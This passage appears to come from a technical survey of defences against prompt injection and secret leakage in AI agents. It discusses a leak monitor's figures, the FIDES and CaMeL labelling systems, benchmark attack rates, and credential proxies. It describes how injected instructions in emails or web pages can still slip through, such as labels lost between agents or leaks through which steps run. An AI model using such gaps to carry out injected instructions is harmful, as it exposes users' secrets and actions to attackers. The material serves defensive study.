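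Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. PRISM reportedly changed only 10.7% of outputs, although 71.2% of tasks leaked without it and 67.9% reached the score at which it stops the model. It might have prevented many leaks at an early agent, so the final output needed no change, but the paper doesn't show this. The paper also reports no false positives on the full benchmark, yet 30.8% of the clean tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, well above the stopping threshold.

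A stage-by-stage analysis raises doubts about what PRISM detects. In 18 of 25 intercepted tasks, the first alarm came while the planner was writing, before any agent had retrieved a secret, so the planner can't have been copying one. Tapwal and colleagues interpret these alarms as early signs of risky intent. Such signs could be useful, but their theorem describes a different mechanism.

The comparison with the other defences is also uneven. The existing scanners ran with default settings, whereas PRISM learned from 195 tasks in the same kind of pipeline, with different secrets. Presidio is mainly a tool for personal data, so its poor result on credentials is unsurprising. The model judge's results match the basic guardrail's in every column. Methods this different are very unlikely to agree that closely over 2,000 tasks, so the 63.1% is weak evidence about model judges, especially since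 the judge in AgentLeak did far better.

PRISM detected at least 95.9% of secrets after each of eight changes to their surface form, while most of the other methods did badly on several of them. But the researchers appear to have changed the secrets in finished outputs, which would leave the signals from the original writing almost unchanged. Their evaluation also excluded attackers who adapt to PRISM. The results are therefore fair evidence for monitoring a model as it writes, but an operator shouldn't expect this to prevent every leak.

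### Labels that follow the data

The harness can track data without judging what a text means. It labels each value when a tool reads it, and the label determines where the value may go. This idea, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

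FIDES uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a value, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. If the agent derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

where ∩ means "the people on both lists", and *z* counts as trusted only if *x* and *y* both do. Before a tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy allows a message only if every recipient is among the permitted readers, and allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it came from trusted data.

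Paraphrasing or encoding a text doesn't remove its label, because the label depends on the data used to produce the text, not on its characters. If the shop's agent translates the configuration file or describes it in one sentence, anyone who isn't allowed to read the file still isn't allowed to read the result.

This also makes labels spread. A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so the harness has to treat it as depending on everything there. Once the configuration file is in the context, every sentence the model writes afterwards carries the file's label. The harness would keep the password out of the staff chat, but it would also block harmless sentences such as "last night's report is empty because the job didn't run".

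FIDES limits the spread by using two models, as does CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind also published in 2025. A planning model chooses the tool calls but doesn't normally read outside data, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023, and both systems add labels to it.

### One email task, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. Costa and colleagues use a task of this kind to compare designs. In a plain agent, the emails enter the context, so the later decision to send a message rests partly on text that outsiders wrote. In FIDES, the task runs as follows:

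1. The planning model calls the email tool. The harness stores the emails in a variable, `emails_0`, and shows the model only that name.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails_0`. The harness stores the answer as `summary_0`, with the combined labels of the emails.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool, with Dana as the recipient and `summary_0` as the text.
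4. The harness checks the labels, replaces the name with the text and sends the message.

Suppose the user, Dana and Ali may read the first email, the user and Dana may read the second, and the user, Dana and Eve may read the third. Only the user and Dana may read the summary, so the harness allows the message to Dana but would block the same message to Ali.

An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient, because the planning model never receives it. It could still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues note that it might make the quarantined model return an empty one. The labels control where the text goes and which actions follow from it, but they don't ensure that it's correct.

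In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole task as a short Python program before any tool runs. CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Policies are Python functions that receive a tool call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. FIDES plans one step at a time, and its planning model may open a variable if it has to. Opening one makes the whole context untrusted, and the harness then blocks many of the agent's tools.

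### Benchmark results and the tasks that get harder

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks, 36 attacker goals, and simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tools. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The task figures are from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks done | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
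| Labels and policies only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that labels alone would block. But averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed only 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

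The zeros follow from the policies, as long as the labels are right. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no such list of attacks and must decide from experience which fields an outsider could write to. Wrongly labelling a field trusted leaves the agent open to attack, and labelling everything untrusted blocks more work.

The hardest tasks for these systems are those where the next action depends on what the data contain. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. This is ordinary office work, but the policy blocks it because it has the same structure as a prompt injection. Such data-dependent tasks make up only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

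FIDES offers a partial solution. The planning model can ask the quarantined model a question whose answer must be yes or no, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model read it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into a variable, and the planning model passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents. An attacker can still get an unwanted meeting scheduled, but can't redirect the agent to another task. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark runs because most of the tasks didn't need it.

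*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Results were less favourable in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), where Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL protecting each agent. Task success fell by 21.6 points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it knew what the data contained. In some cases, an agent that couldn't find the right date or machine returned data for a nearby one, and the program that had called it continued anyway.

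Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. The average rate of successful attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. But the 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without protection, the rate was 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. An operator with a current model would therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks in exchange for a benefit that this benchmark can barely detect. The case for labels rests on attacks designed to defeat the specific model being used. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which some such attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

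### Where labels leak

Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in that study had the same cause. One agent correctly treated a web page as untrusted, but put text from the page into its request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusted the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by keeping the labels attached between agents. The attack rate then fell to zero, but task success on AssetOpsBench also fell, by another 3.2 points on average.

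Labels can also miss information that leaks through which steps a program runs. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the second assignment never runs, and CaMeL's interpreter may still label the value "trusted" even though it depends on the email. FIDES has a similar gap, because anyone who can observe the order of its tool calls may be able to infer something about the data behind them. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

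Both systems also assume that the user is honest. Kolluri and colleagues do not try to defend against malicious users or mistakes by the model, and FIDES by default treats replies to the user as harmless. These assumptions suit an assistant that works for one employee, but a shop whose customers talk to the agent would also have to check the agent's replies and treat customers' messages as untrusted.

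### Making labels cheaper

Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare an agent that uses labels with an unprotected one, because a careful operator wouldn't let an unprotected agent act alone. If a person has to approve every action with consequences, labels save work by showing which actions are safe without approval. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this cut approvals on AgentDojo from 36.8 to 19.2 per run, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels.

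Part of the saving comes from letting the user approve a source of instructions once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy instead of approving ten actions. This makes that decision riskier, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email has approved everything that follows from it.

CaMeL writes its plan in advance, so a program can check the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests it against rules about the order of actions, such as "isolating a computer from the network requires approval". If a plan omits the approval step, it fails the check, and the planning model receives the sequence of steps that broke the rule and can repair the plan. The translation simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

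### Credentials the agent never receives

Labels are for secrets that the agent has to handle. The agent usually doesn't have to handle a password, because it only needs what the password gives access to.

Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes a common mistake. A developer writes a tool for sending notifications and makes the service's key one of its arguments. Because the model fills in the arguments, the developer also has to put the key in the system prompt, where it stays for the whole session. An instruction never to reveal the key is then a rule that exists only in the prompt. Ignore files for coding agents don't help either, since they stop the agent from opening certain files by itself but don't affect text that the developer's code puts into the prompt.

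Removing the key from the tool's arguments solves this. The model supplies the recipient and the message, and the tool's code fetches the key when it runs. The online shop's separate database service, described earlier, uses the same design.

Agents that write and run their own code need stronger separation from credentials, because that code can read whatever is stored beside it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older setup that ran the agent and its code in the same container as the user's credentials. Anthropic's newer service runs the code in a separate sandbox. For agents that work in Slack, Anthropic documents a sandbox that contains no credentials. Every outgoing request passes through a proxy, which adds the right credential and blocks any request that matches no rule.

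The separation has to hold for every credential. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* describes a similar vault and proxy, and concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials. But it also mentions an access token for code repositories that is added to the sandbox's local settings when a session starts. The agent doesn't handle this token directly, but keeping it outside the sandbox would protect it better.

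If the separation is complete, the agent can't disclose the credential in any form, including paraphrased, encoded or in parts, because it never has the credential. Anthropic states that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't be exfiltrated from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. As with any capability-bound rule, someone still has to confirm that the agent can't get the credential by another route. The main drawback is that a developer has to build and maintain the service, which becomes a target for conventional attacks because it holds the credentials.

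### What withholding leaves open

An agent that can't read a password can still use it through a service that logs in on the agent's behalf. If the shop's service runs any query it receives, an injected instruction could make the agent delete orders or fetch every customer's address. The service therefore needs its own limits, such as a database account that can read only the sales tables.

For money, such limits belong in a gateway outside the agent. In one of Brooker's examples, the gateway permits only refunds below 500, which caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. Another of his policies allows one refund per order, for no more than the original price, which limits the total loss even if an attacker controls every call the agent makes. Code can check these rules on tool calls, so withholding a credential from the agent moves part of the problem to checks that software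 does well.

Withholding also fails for secrets that the agent must read to do its work. But some tasks that involve a secret don't require the agent to read it. To print a delivery label, an agent can pass the customer's address from one tool to another in a variable of the kind FIDES uses. To find out whether the shop delivers to that address, it can call a function that returns yes or no.

A medical assistant can't summarise a patient's history unless a model reads it. Labels can restrict who receives the summary, but they can't show whether it includes a diagnosis that the recipient has no need to know. To check that, the operator has to rely on a judge, with error rates like those above, or on a person.
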